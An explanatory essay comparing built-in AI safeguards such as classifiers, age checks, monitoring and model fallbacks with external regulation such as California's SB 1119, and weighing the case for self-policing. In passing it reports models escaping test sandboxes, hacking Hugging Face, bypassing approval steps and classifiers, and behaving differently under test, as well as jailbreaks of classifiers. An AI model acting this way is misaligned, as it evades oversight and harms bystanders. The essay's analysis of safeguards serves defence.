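# Built-in product safeguards and external regulation as ways to limit harm from AI

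## What the two routes are and how they differ

Companies and governments limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. A company can build protections into its product, or a public authority can set rules and make the company obey them. Both often apply to the same product, such as a chatbot that teenagers use for homework.

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users under 18 in August 2026. Its system estimates each user's age and moves anyone who seems to be under 18, or who gives an age between 13 and 17, into the teen version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a student who asks for a quick answer to an algebra problem may get guiding questions instead, and a reminder can appear when the student seems to be avoiding the assignment. The teen version also follows stricter rules on self-harm by default, and OpenAI notifies parents who have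 linked their account to their child's in what it describes as limited high-risk situations. OpenAI wrote these rules, chose the situations that trigger a notice, and tests its own models against the rules.

California handles the same harm by law. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A company whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm will have to alert the parents, and may face legal liability if it fails to act. The company must also determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. From July 2027 it must assess the risks to children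 before offering a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must submit to independent audits, according to the bill digest that CalMatters publishes.

A built-in safeguard is a protection that is part of the AI product and acts before or during use. Examples include age checks, filters on a chatbot's answers, and refusals that the model learned in training. External regulation means binding rules that a public authority outside the company sets and enforces. Advice for parents on a company's website doesn't count as a built-in safeguard, because the chatbot behaves the same whether or not anyone reads it. An industry association's code of conduct, however strict, isn't external regulation, because no public authority sets or enforces it.

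### Four questions that tell the routes apart

The routes differ in who decides what is safe enough, who pays, who checks, and whether anyone acts before harm or only after it.

No system detects suicidal intent perfectly, so someone has to decide how sure a system must be before it notifies a parent. A low threshold sends parents alarms over song lyrics and essays on *Romeo and Juliet*, while a high one leaves some real cries for help unreported. When a company adds this safeguard voluntarily, it sets the threshold itself. Under external regulation, a legislature or an agency can set it, though it may not do so in any detail. According to Lecher, the duty in SB 1119 begins when the chatbot detects a threat. A duty defined that way still leaves much of the decision to whoever builds the detector.

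Both routes cost companies money. A company that adds a safeguard pays for engineering and testing, and may lose customers who find the product too cautious. Regulation brings compliance costs. These fall first on companies, which typically pass them on to consumers, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Taxpayers also fund the agency that enforces the rules. One difference is that a rule imposes costs on competitors too, whereas a company acting by itself bears them alone. If neither route prevents the harm, the victim bears the loss first and has to seek compensation afterwards.

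OpenAI tests its own teen protections and has begun to publish results in the documents that accompany its models. Outsiders can still find gaps: TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that the age estimate can be wrong and that automated protections cannot make every answer appropriate. Under SB 1119, independent auditors do the checking, but their reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a summary of the bill. The public may therefore see more of the company's own tests than of the outside audit, even though the company chooses what to publish and an auditor has less reason to flatter the product. Regulation also needs an enforcer with legal authority, technical skill and a budget. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none because it creates an illusion of oversight.

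Of the four differences, timing is the least clear-cut. A built-in safeguard by definition acts before or during use, but regulation can act at almost any point. Licences and required tests apply before release, while duties to report incidents or take down harmful content apply after something has gone wrong. The strictest form of regulation is approval in advance, under which a company may not sell a product until an authority has cleared it. SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before release, but the company performs it, so the requirement falls short of approval in advance.

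The biggest difference is who decides what is safe enough. Two companies could ship identical age checks, one by choice and the other because regulation required it. Only the first could later weaken its check without breaking the law.

### How one model reaches many products

So far the homework chatbot has had one company behind it, but many AI products have at least two because they run on general-purpose models. These models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, answering questions or producing computer code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that companies often adapt such models to particular fields.

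Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, uses it in its own chatbot, and sells access to other businesses. A tutoring firm instructs the model to act as a maths teacher and adds a school login and a filter. A bank uses the same model to answer customers, and a software firm turns it into a coding assistant. The company that trained the model is the developer. The other three are deployers, meaning companies that build a product on a model, often one that someone else trained. The product maker is the company that provides the finished product to users. OpenAI has all three roles for ChatGPT. The tutoring firm is the product maker for the maths tutor, and its customers may never learn whose model they are using.

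A protection's place in this chain determines which products have it. If the developer trains the model to respond carefully to talk of suicide, the tutor, the bank's assistant and the coding tool all start with that behaviour, but if the tutoring firm adds an age check, only the tutor has it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that products can also inherit a security flaw from the underlying model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. A deployer can then change the model's behaviour, including behaviour added for safety, without asking the developer.

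Responsibility along the chain was already disputed in 2024, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed public comments on who should answer for harm. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes the software company Salesforce, which argued that its customers, not Salesforce, know the risk to the affected person. The developer Anthropic objected to rules that would hold developers solely responsible for all potential harms. Both companies had an obvious interest in taking these positions. NTIA left the division of responsibility to courts, agencies and legislatures.

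### Promises, lawsuits and mandates

People often mistake three other arrangements for one of the two routes.

Voluntary commitments are promises that a company makes about its own conduct, with no authority to enforce them. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. Commitments differ from built-in safeguards because a company can make either one without the other. They also differ from regulation, but a legislature can make them enforceable. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, lets the state's attorney general sue a developer for up to $1 million if it breaks the safety framework it wrote and published.

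Product liability is the legal duty of a product maker to pay for harm that a defective product causes. It resembles regulation in that it is binding and courts enforce it, but no authority writes a rule beforehand for the company to follow. An injured person has to sue, and a court then decides whether the product was defective. The threat of a lawsuit may prompt a company to add safeguards, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein treat liability as both a response to harm and a way of preventing it.

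Laws that require safeguards, such as SB 1119, belong to both routes. An older California law, SB 243 of 2025, is another example. Its text, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. ChatGPT for Teens has break reminders and cues that identify ChatGPT as AI, but a teenager who sees one can't tell whether OpenAI chose to include it or the law required it.

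### When the choice is real

Under laws like these, safeguards and regulation often work together. The rule needs a safeguard to act on the conversation because no inspector is present. OpenAI itself publicly backed SB 1119. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised the bill's requirements for age checks, independent audits and crisis support, and described ChatGPT for Teens as reflecting the same approach.

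The dates don't show whether the bill influenced OpenAI's teen version or the other way around. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that legislators introduced the bill in February and that the state Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May. OpenAI launched the teen version on August 18, and the Assembly passed an amended bill on August 31. OpenAI may have built early what it expected the law to require, legislators may have felt safer requiring what a large company had shown it could build, or both. The product is therefore not clear evidence for either route.

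A government has to choose between the two routes when it decides whether to let companies set their own safety standards. A legislature can require companies to alert parents, or it can let each company decide when to alert them. It can't fully do both, because a standard that a company is free to change doesn't bind it. A government can also conclude that no safeguard is good enough. Illinois banned AI therapy chatbots in 2025 out of concern for users' safety, and the ban applied even to products with excellent safeguards.

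### Placing the dispute

The LawAI guide offers a way to identify what people disagree about. Curl and Rozenshtein wrote it after a year in which US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, on subjects that had little in common besides being labeled AI. They propose that lawmakers decide which harm they want to address, what kind of intervention suits it, and which actor the intervention should target.

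They distinguish misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. The homework chatbot mainly raises concerns about psychological harm. The type of harm matters to the dispute because someone can consistently trust companies to handle teenagers' late-night conversations but not to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon. People arguing about AI safeguards in general can easily have different harms in mind.

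Most of the disagreement over the two routes is about the kind of intervention. Curl and Rozenshtein list seven considerations on this question, including whether to prevent harm or respond to it, whether anyone can enforce the rule, and whether regulation is the right tool at all. Their alternatives to regulation include technical standards, government purchasing and pressure from customers. Because they write for lawmakers, they don't treat safeguards that a company adopts voluntarily as a separate category. They cover them mostly by suggesting that market pressure may be enough for some harms as consumers get better at judging AI products. A comparison of the two routes should give voluntary safeguards the same weight as the other options, because leaving the standard to the company is also a government decision.

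The last question is which actor to target. The guide follows AI through seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and the dispute over safeguards mainly concerns two groups in between, developers and deployers. One of the guide's principles, taken from the law of accidents, is that responsibility should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This is hard to apply when several actors could have prevented the same harm. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the deployer could have added a warning, and the user could have checked the advice.

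Context helps to some extent in deciding where a protection belongs. Sexual images of children are harmful wherever they appear, so a protection early in the chain loses little by ignoring the circumstances. Whether a fabricated news story is deception or satire depends on how people circulate it, which only someone further down the chain can see. A teenager's message about suicide falls between these cases. It could be a cry for help or part of an essay for health class, and the company that runs the product is more likely to know the user's age and what they were working on. But the developer shaped how the model answers. ChatGPT for Teens is developed and run by the same company, but the tutoring firm's product involves two, so whoever writes a rule has to specify which of them it binds.

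## How safeguards are built into an AI product

Suppose the tutoring firm extends its maths tutor to biology, and a student asks how laboratories grow the virus for a live vaccine. The question is ordinary in a biology class, but someone who wanted to use a virus as a weapon could also ask it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives live vaccines as one example of why useful and dangerous biology are hard to separate. The tutor can have up to seven layers of protection around this question. The developer put some of them in place months before the student asked, the tutoring firm added others, and one starts working only after the answer has appeared.

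### Before the question arrives

A general-purpose model learns from an enormous body of text, and only its developer can leave out documents it shouldn't learn from, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. This filtering can't account for who will later use the model or what they will ask. It also can't remove an ability that the model picks up from harmless material. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5 model on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Models of this class outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task. The test wasn't an experiment on data selection, but it suggests that leaving out the obvious documents may not be enough. Removing far more, such as all of virology, would also leave the model unable to help virology students.

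The developer then rates sample answers and trains the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones more often. The trained model declines some requests outright, but for others the developer may prefer a careful reply. Anthropic's training team used advice from ThroughLine, a specialist in online crisis support, to shape how the company's Claude models respond in conversations about self-harm.

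Refusal training works on the meaning of a conversation, so it can catch a dangerous request that contains no suspicious words. But it relies only on the conversation. As Willems points out in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, a legitimate scientist and a malicious user can ask similar questions, and the prompt doesn't show the full circumstances of the work. Testing is also less reassuring than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model may refuse more reliably during testing than in the released product.

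At this stage, the tutoring firm contributes mainly by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The firm might use it to tell the model that the users are school pupils, that it should give explanations instead of finished homework, and that it should keep to the syllabus. This gives the model context that the developer doesn't have. But a system prompt doesn't detect anything by itself, and it works only as well as the model follows it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit constraints in pursuit of a user's goals, which still leaves some failures. Developers also write system prompts for their own products, and changing one is a quick way to correct a model that is already in use.

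### While the product is answering

One or more classifiers then check the student's question. A classifier is a separate program, usually a much smaller AI model, that reads requests or answers and flags those that look harmful. The developer can run classifiers on all traffic to its model, from every product. The tutoring firm can add its own, for instance to catch bullying.

Classifiers distinguish well between topics but are much worse at distinguishing between the people asking about them. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to recognise four kinds of request: prohibited ones, such as writing ransomware; benign ones, such as debugging; and, between these, two groups of dual-use requests, which can serve either attack or defence. The riskier dual-use group includes breaking into a network to test its security. This is routine work for some professionals, but a criminal could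 send the same request word for word. Anthropic notes that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

Account controls can supply some of that missing information. The tutoring firm knows that its user logged in through a school, while the developer may see only that the request came from the tutoring firm. Companies use age checks to add restrictions for minors, and can use identity checks to relax restrictions for professionals. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, and gives those it accepts access to models with fewer restrictions in their field.

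An account check establishes only the fact it tests for. A vetted biologist can still have bad intentions, and a pupil can borrow a parent's login. Some facts are also hard to establish. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Accounts can also be easy to create. Anthropic describes industrial-scale attempts to copy its models' abilities through thousands of fake accounts.

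If the tutor can only write text, the worst it can do is give a bad answer. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions, such as running code or sending email. The product maker can limit those actions by withholding a tool, confining the agent to an isolated computer, or requiring a person to approve certain steps. An advantage of these limits is that they don't depend on recognising a harmful purpose. For example, an agent that has no means of sending email can't leak a pupil's essay that way, whatever prompted the attempt.

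The limits depend on correct set-up. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a configuration error in an outside evaluator's test environment. The models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the faulty isolation was the most important protection. Approval steps can also fail. In testing, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could sometimes bypass them, as well as the classifiers used in place of a human approver.

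### After the answer

Monitoring can find some misuse that no check on a single exchange can, because it becomes visible only across many requests. Monitoring comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can lead the company to close an account, retrain a classifier or change the model's training.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that Anthropic uses. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude briefly assesses whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't account for any harm that both overlooked. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered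 large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Because the same model writes the response and the assessment, the assessments improve as the models do, but one weakness in the model could spoil both.

Monitoring requires someone to keep records. When Anthropic launched its Mythos-class models for business customers in June 2026, it required all traffic to be retained for 30 days. It has since developed a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that this system entered public beta in November. It moves part of the monitoring from the developer to the deployer. The change better protects confidential data, and automated checks still run, but a customer that was misusing the model would be the first to review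 the evidence.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

A classifier can mistakenly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Many classifiers produce a score, and the company sets the threshold at which blocking starts, as it does for alerts to parents.

A hypothetical service receives one billion requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest.

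| | Requests per day | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 999,990,000 | 999,990 | 998,990,010 |

The classifier blocks about 1.01 million requests, of which 9,500 (0.94%) are harmful. Nearly all its blocks are mistakes because harmful requests are so rare, even though it correctly allows 99.9% of harmless requests. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the same classifier would block 9.5 million harmful requests and 990,000 harmless ones, and about 91% of its blocks would be correct.

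Suppose the company picks a stricter threshold, at which the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Misses fall from 500 to 100 a day, but wrongful blocks rise from one million to ten million. The company therefore blocks about 22,500 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Whether this is worth it depends on the harm. It would be absurd for rude jokes, but I suspect few people would object if each extra catch prevented serious help with a biological weapon.

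Better classifiers reduce this trade-off but do not eliminate it. Willems observes that even a classifier that detects 99.9999% of harmful requests will miss some at scale. If it received 10,000 harmful requests a day, it would miss about one every hundred days.

Extra layers of safeguards also help, though less than multiplying their miss rates would lead you to expect. If two classifiers each missed 5% of harmful requests independently, only 25 of 10,000 harmful requests would get past both. But classifiers that learned from similar examples tend to miss similar requests, so more would get through.

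### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on both kinds of error, letting harmful requests through and refusing harmless ones. In February 2025 it described Constitutional Classifiers, which it built mainly to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical-weapon substances. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from these rules. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

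An updated version did better. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares it with a model that had only its built-in safety training. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past the safeguards, succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. These rates are for deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. In a public contest to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful questions.

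The classifiers caused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries to be refused and raised computing costs by 23.7%. At the illustrative billion requests a day, that would mean 3.8 million more wrongful refusals daily. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the successor system, acknowledges that both effects limited how widely the company could use the original.

The first version judged requests and answers separately, which was a weakness because an answer can look harmless without the question. In the successor, Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that examines the whole exchange. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but increased computing costs by 50%.

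To reduce computation, the researchers added a lightweight first check that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because they only lead to a second look, which the user never notices. False negatives are more serious because an exchange that the first check clears never gets the second look. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a small program that looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activations. The model already computes these numbers while producing an answer, so reusing them takes almost no extra computation.

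During a month of use on one Claude model, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than the original system's. Anthropic estimates that it needs roughly 1% more computing. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This count of vulnerabilities can't be compared with the earlier 4.4%, which is the share of attacks that succeeded in a test.

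The improvement is large, but a classifier with the new refusal rate that caught 95% of harmful requests in the illustrative traffic would still refuse about 500,000 harmless requests a day. Because harmful requests are rare, fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced the same trade-off with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with more safeguards. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). According to SC World, the cybersecurity safeguards again put a probe in front of a classifier.

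When a classifier fired, the request went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. A false positive does less harm this way, because the student with the vaccine question would get a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. The fallback also denies attackers much of what they would want from the newer model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with the fallback in place performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

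Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer the safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and blocked almost all biology requests, because it wanted to release the model's other abilities without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier.

According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users far more than others. Someone drafting advertisements might never see the fallback, while a biologist would run into it constantly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in launch week. The same question got a normal response soon afterwards.

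One of the launch safeguards reduced the model's effectiveness at developing advanced language models without notifying users. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's reasoning, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, was that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust against people probing it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Within days the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to a visible fallback. Hidden safeguards also have a drawback that the error rates don't measure, because users who don't know that a safeguard has acted can't report a false positive and may trust a bad answer.

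The next revision made the filters stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the technique allowed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

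In August Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and produced new training data from the revised rules. After retraining the classifier, Anthropic checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The student's question is close to this boundary because it is both a biology lesson and a question about growing a virus.

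The cybersecurity safeguards followed in September, with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic told programmers to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. The 60% therefore overstates how much better the classifier had become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. A fall in interventions in either field also doesn't show how many more harmful requests got through.

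Developers can also widen the margin again for more capable models. Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it had stronger cybersecurity abilities than Fable 5. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

In November 2026, the safeguards on the newest version, Fable 5.2, still sent many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models. This switch is automatic in most Claude applications. A company that builds on the model through Anthropic's programming interface has to configure it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If the tutoring firm skipped that step, a student whose vaccine question triggered the classifier could get a refusal, while someone who asked the same question in Anthropic's own chatbot would get an answer from an older model.

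## The argument for relying on product makers

Anthropic decided for itself when to narrow Fable 5's biology filters, and how far. Some people think AI safety should generally work this way, with product makers choosing the protections and governments staying out of the design. The best-known advocate of this view in 2026 was David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

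In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and asked the US government to exempt their safety talks from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, replied on X that the companies could simply slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told them to stop pretending they needed an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability.

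On September 14 the White House technology adviser told CBS News that keeping AI safe is up to its developers, according to Cunningham, Kent and Picchi in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He told Bloomberg the same day that safety is a basic obligation, which companies shouldn't trade for exemptions from antitrust law or liability. He mainly objects to requiring approval in advance. He would accept transparency and auditing standards if the auditors had no ties to any AI company, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on the Bloomberg interview.

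Many founders also like the hands-off approach. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week in October as very enthusiastic about the White House's stance. In late September, President Trump had hosted technology executives for the signing of a voluntary safety pact. The founders' enthusiasm is good evidence of what they want from the government but little evidence of whether their products are safe, since they save compliance costs whether or not the products are safe.

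Neither Sacks nor the founders lay their case out step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The best place to stop harm is at its source, inside the product.
2. A product maker can change its product faster than a legislature can change a law.
3. Customers and reputation reward safety.
4. Approval in advance delays useful products and protects incumbents.

The conclusion is that governments should leave the protections to product makers and let them sell without prior approval.

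### Premise 1: stop harm inside the product

This premise is hard to dispute for harm that happens in a conversation, because even a strict law relies on a safeguard to act on that harm.

A 2024 article on Data Science Central, a website for data professionals, supports the premise with a comparison from medicine. It notes that medicines often do harm through the same biological targets that make them useful, so patients sometimes need one medicine to counter another. For example, an opioid overdose can kill by slowing breathing, and naloxone reverses it by blocking the receptors that opioids act on. By analogy, the article proposes AI systems that monitor other AI systems and their outputs.

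The same ability to understand language that lets one model write a dangerous answer lets another, used as a classifier, recognise it. No team of human reviewers could read a billion requests a day.

But naloxone is itself an approved drug. Its makers had to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it worked and was safe enough to use, so ambulance crews don't have to rely on the manufacturer's claims alone. Developers can release an AI classifier without outside approval. The article itself describes the pharmaceutical industry as one of the most regulated in the United States, and it proposes technical measures for AI in addition to laws. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a technology can supply its own remedy, but it doesn't support doing without regulation, because medicine has both. If anything, it suggests that someone outside the company should test the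 remedy.

Naloxone is also separate from the opioid, and someone else usually carries it and gives it after the overdose has begun. A tablet that combines an opioid with naloxone to discourage injection is closer to a built-in safeguard, and those tablets also needed approval.

Sacks could reply that AI filters need outside testing less than drugs do. People start attacking a new filter on the day of its release, and the company can repair it quickly, whereas a drug company can't alter pills that patients have already taken. This argument is reasonable for filters whose failures become public, but weaker where an attacker who finds a gap has good reason to keep it secret.

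Some harm also starts outside any product. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A filter on a customer's chatbot wouldn't apply in such a case. Other harm starts in a product and continues elsewhere. Data Science Central's own examples include deepfakes and cloned voices, which spread through websites and phone calls that the maker of the tool doesn't control. The article suggests searching the web for AI tools and tracking their harmful outputs, which someone other than the product maker would mostly have to do.

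### Premise 2: products change faster than laws

Recent cases mostly bear this premise out.

| Change | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible | Launch, June 9, 2026 | June 2026 | Days |
| OpenAI pauses some training and announces new controls after the Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | By August 18, 2026 | Seven weeks at most |
| Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filters | Launch, June 9, 2026 | August 2026 | Two to three months |
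| California enacts SB 1119 | Bill introduced, February 2026 | Signed September 10, 2026 | About seven months |
| SB 1119's risk assessments become compulsory | Bill introduced, February 2026 | July 2027 | About 17 months |

The table measures the products' response times from when the problem appeared or the model launched, but the law's only from when legislators introduced a bill, so if anything it understates how slow the law was. However, OpenAI hadn't finished its repair by August 18. According to Kahn, the pause had lasted two weeks, but some of the largest training runs were still on hold while the company put the new controls in place.

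Congress has been slower than California. In March 2026, Sacks said Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). In October, KQED still described the country as further from governing AI than a few years earlier.

The gap in speed nearly disappears when companies and regulators dealt with the same problem. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens the year after Adam Raine's death, 23 days before Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law. A separate version for teenagers takes more work than a new filter, and OpenAI was still ahead of the law, part of which won't apply until 2027. But a company's ability to act within days is of limited use if it takes many months to decide to act.

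How much faster product makers can act than government also depends on which part of government is involved. The US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 within three weeks of its launch, using powers it already had. The speed argument is therefore a good reason not to write the details of a filter into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to let an agency set and revise them.

Companies can also cut back on safety quickly. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, and later left the team with 1% to 2%. Arbel, a law professor who wants governments to reward safety, uses the example to show that even a rich company may spend its next dollar on something other than safety. It also shows how easily a company can drop a commitment, without the legislative vote needed to repeal a legal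 duty.

### Premise 3: customers and reputation reward safety

Arbel's main historical evidence on this premise is the seat belt. In 1956 Ford offered belts for an extra $9 as part of Lifeguard, a safety campaign championed by the executive Robert McNamara. The campaign gave Ford no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly grumbled that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." In 1959 Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let its competitors use the design. Volvo later became one of the best-known car brands in the world, and it says seat belts have since saved more than a million lives.

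Arbel concludes that Volvo saw a demand for safety that its rivals had missed. That may be right, but one success and one failure could have other explanations. Ford's customers had to pay extra and think about crashing, while every Volvo buyer got the belt as standard. Volvo's reputation also grew over decades and for more than one reason, so its example offers little reassurance to a company that needs sales this year.

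Volvo's example shows that a company can do well by selling safety, but its competitors evidently didn't feel much pressure to follow. Volvo made seat belts standard nine years before US law required them in new cars. Three-point belts took decades to become the norm, even though other carmakers could have copied the design for free.

Seat belts should also be an easy case, because a buyer can see the belt, try it on and expect to benefit from it personally. Buyers can judge some AI safeguards almost as easily. A parent can check whether a chatbot offers break reminders and parental controls. A bank can count how often its assistant misinforms customers, and switch suppliers if it does so too often. But neither can easily tell how often the underlying model would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Ordinary use almost never reveals this, and a proper test requires expertise that most customers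 don't have.

Customers notice false positives. A biologist using Fable 5 sees every harmless question that the filter sends to a weaker model, but not the harmful requests it stops. Complaints will therefore tend to push companies towards looser filters. This is useful when a filter is as broad as Fable 5's was at launch, but the pressure continues once the filter is about right, because most of the people endangered by a missed request aren't customers.

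Externalities are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* argues that the story of Big Tech over the last quarter century is largely one of externalities that nobody properly accounted for. The attack on Hugging Face is an example, because Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's research and couldn't have avoided the attack by choosing a safer supplier.

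### Rewards that could make safety pay

Governments can try to make this premise hold by adding rewards of their own. Arbel suggests a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a reason to work on rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of new treatments. Customers could also get a credit, say 10% of the price, for using a safety-certified AI service. This would influence foreign developers who want American customers, much as US tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances led manufacturers abroad to redesign their products. Arbel would also give safer companies priority in government purchasing.

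Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety and a public leaderboard. Prestige is a cheaper incentive than money, and there is some evidence that it works. The Baldrige Award, which the US government created in 1987 to promote quality in business, carries no cash prize, yet an official analysis put its benefits at roughly 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a voluntary US safety programme, whose members get a flag to fly, have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. Both figures probably overstate the schemes' benefits, because the agency that runs the Baldrige programme commissioned the analysis, and workplaces that are already safe are the most likely to join the safety programme.

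Congressman Sam Liccardo would go further and add penalties. An opinion piece from his office calls for a "referee" to determine which AI products are the safest. Those products would set the standard by which every company received a benefit or a sanction. One advantage is that the standard could rise as products improved, without a new law each time.

All these schemes need a good measure of safety, and Arbel concedes that the field lacks one. Many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so a company could earn a safety reward just by making its models more capable. Arbel thinks companies would struggle to reach the top of a leaderboard by faking results, which seems optimistic now that models can often detect whether they are being tested or used for real.

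Rewards can also discourage sharing, because a developer has a reason to keep a better safety technique secret if safety attracts customers. Volvo, by contrast, let everyone use its seat belt design. Arbel proposes letting developers patent safety techniques but requiring them to license the patents to competitors at modest rates.

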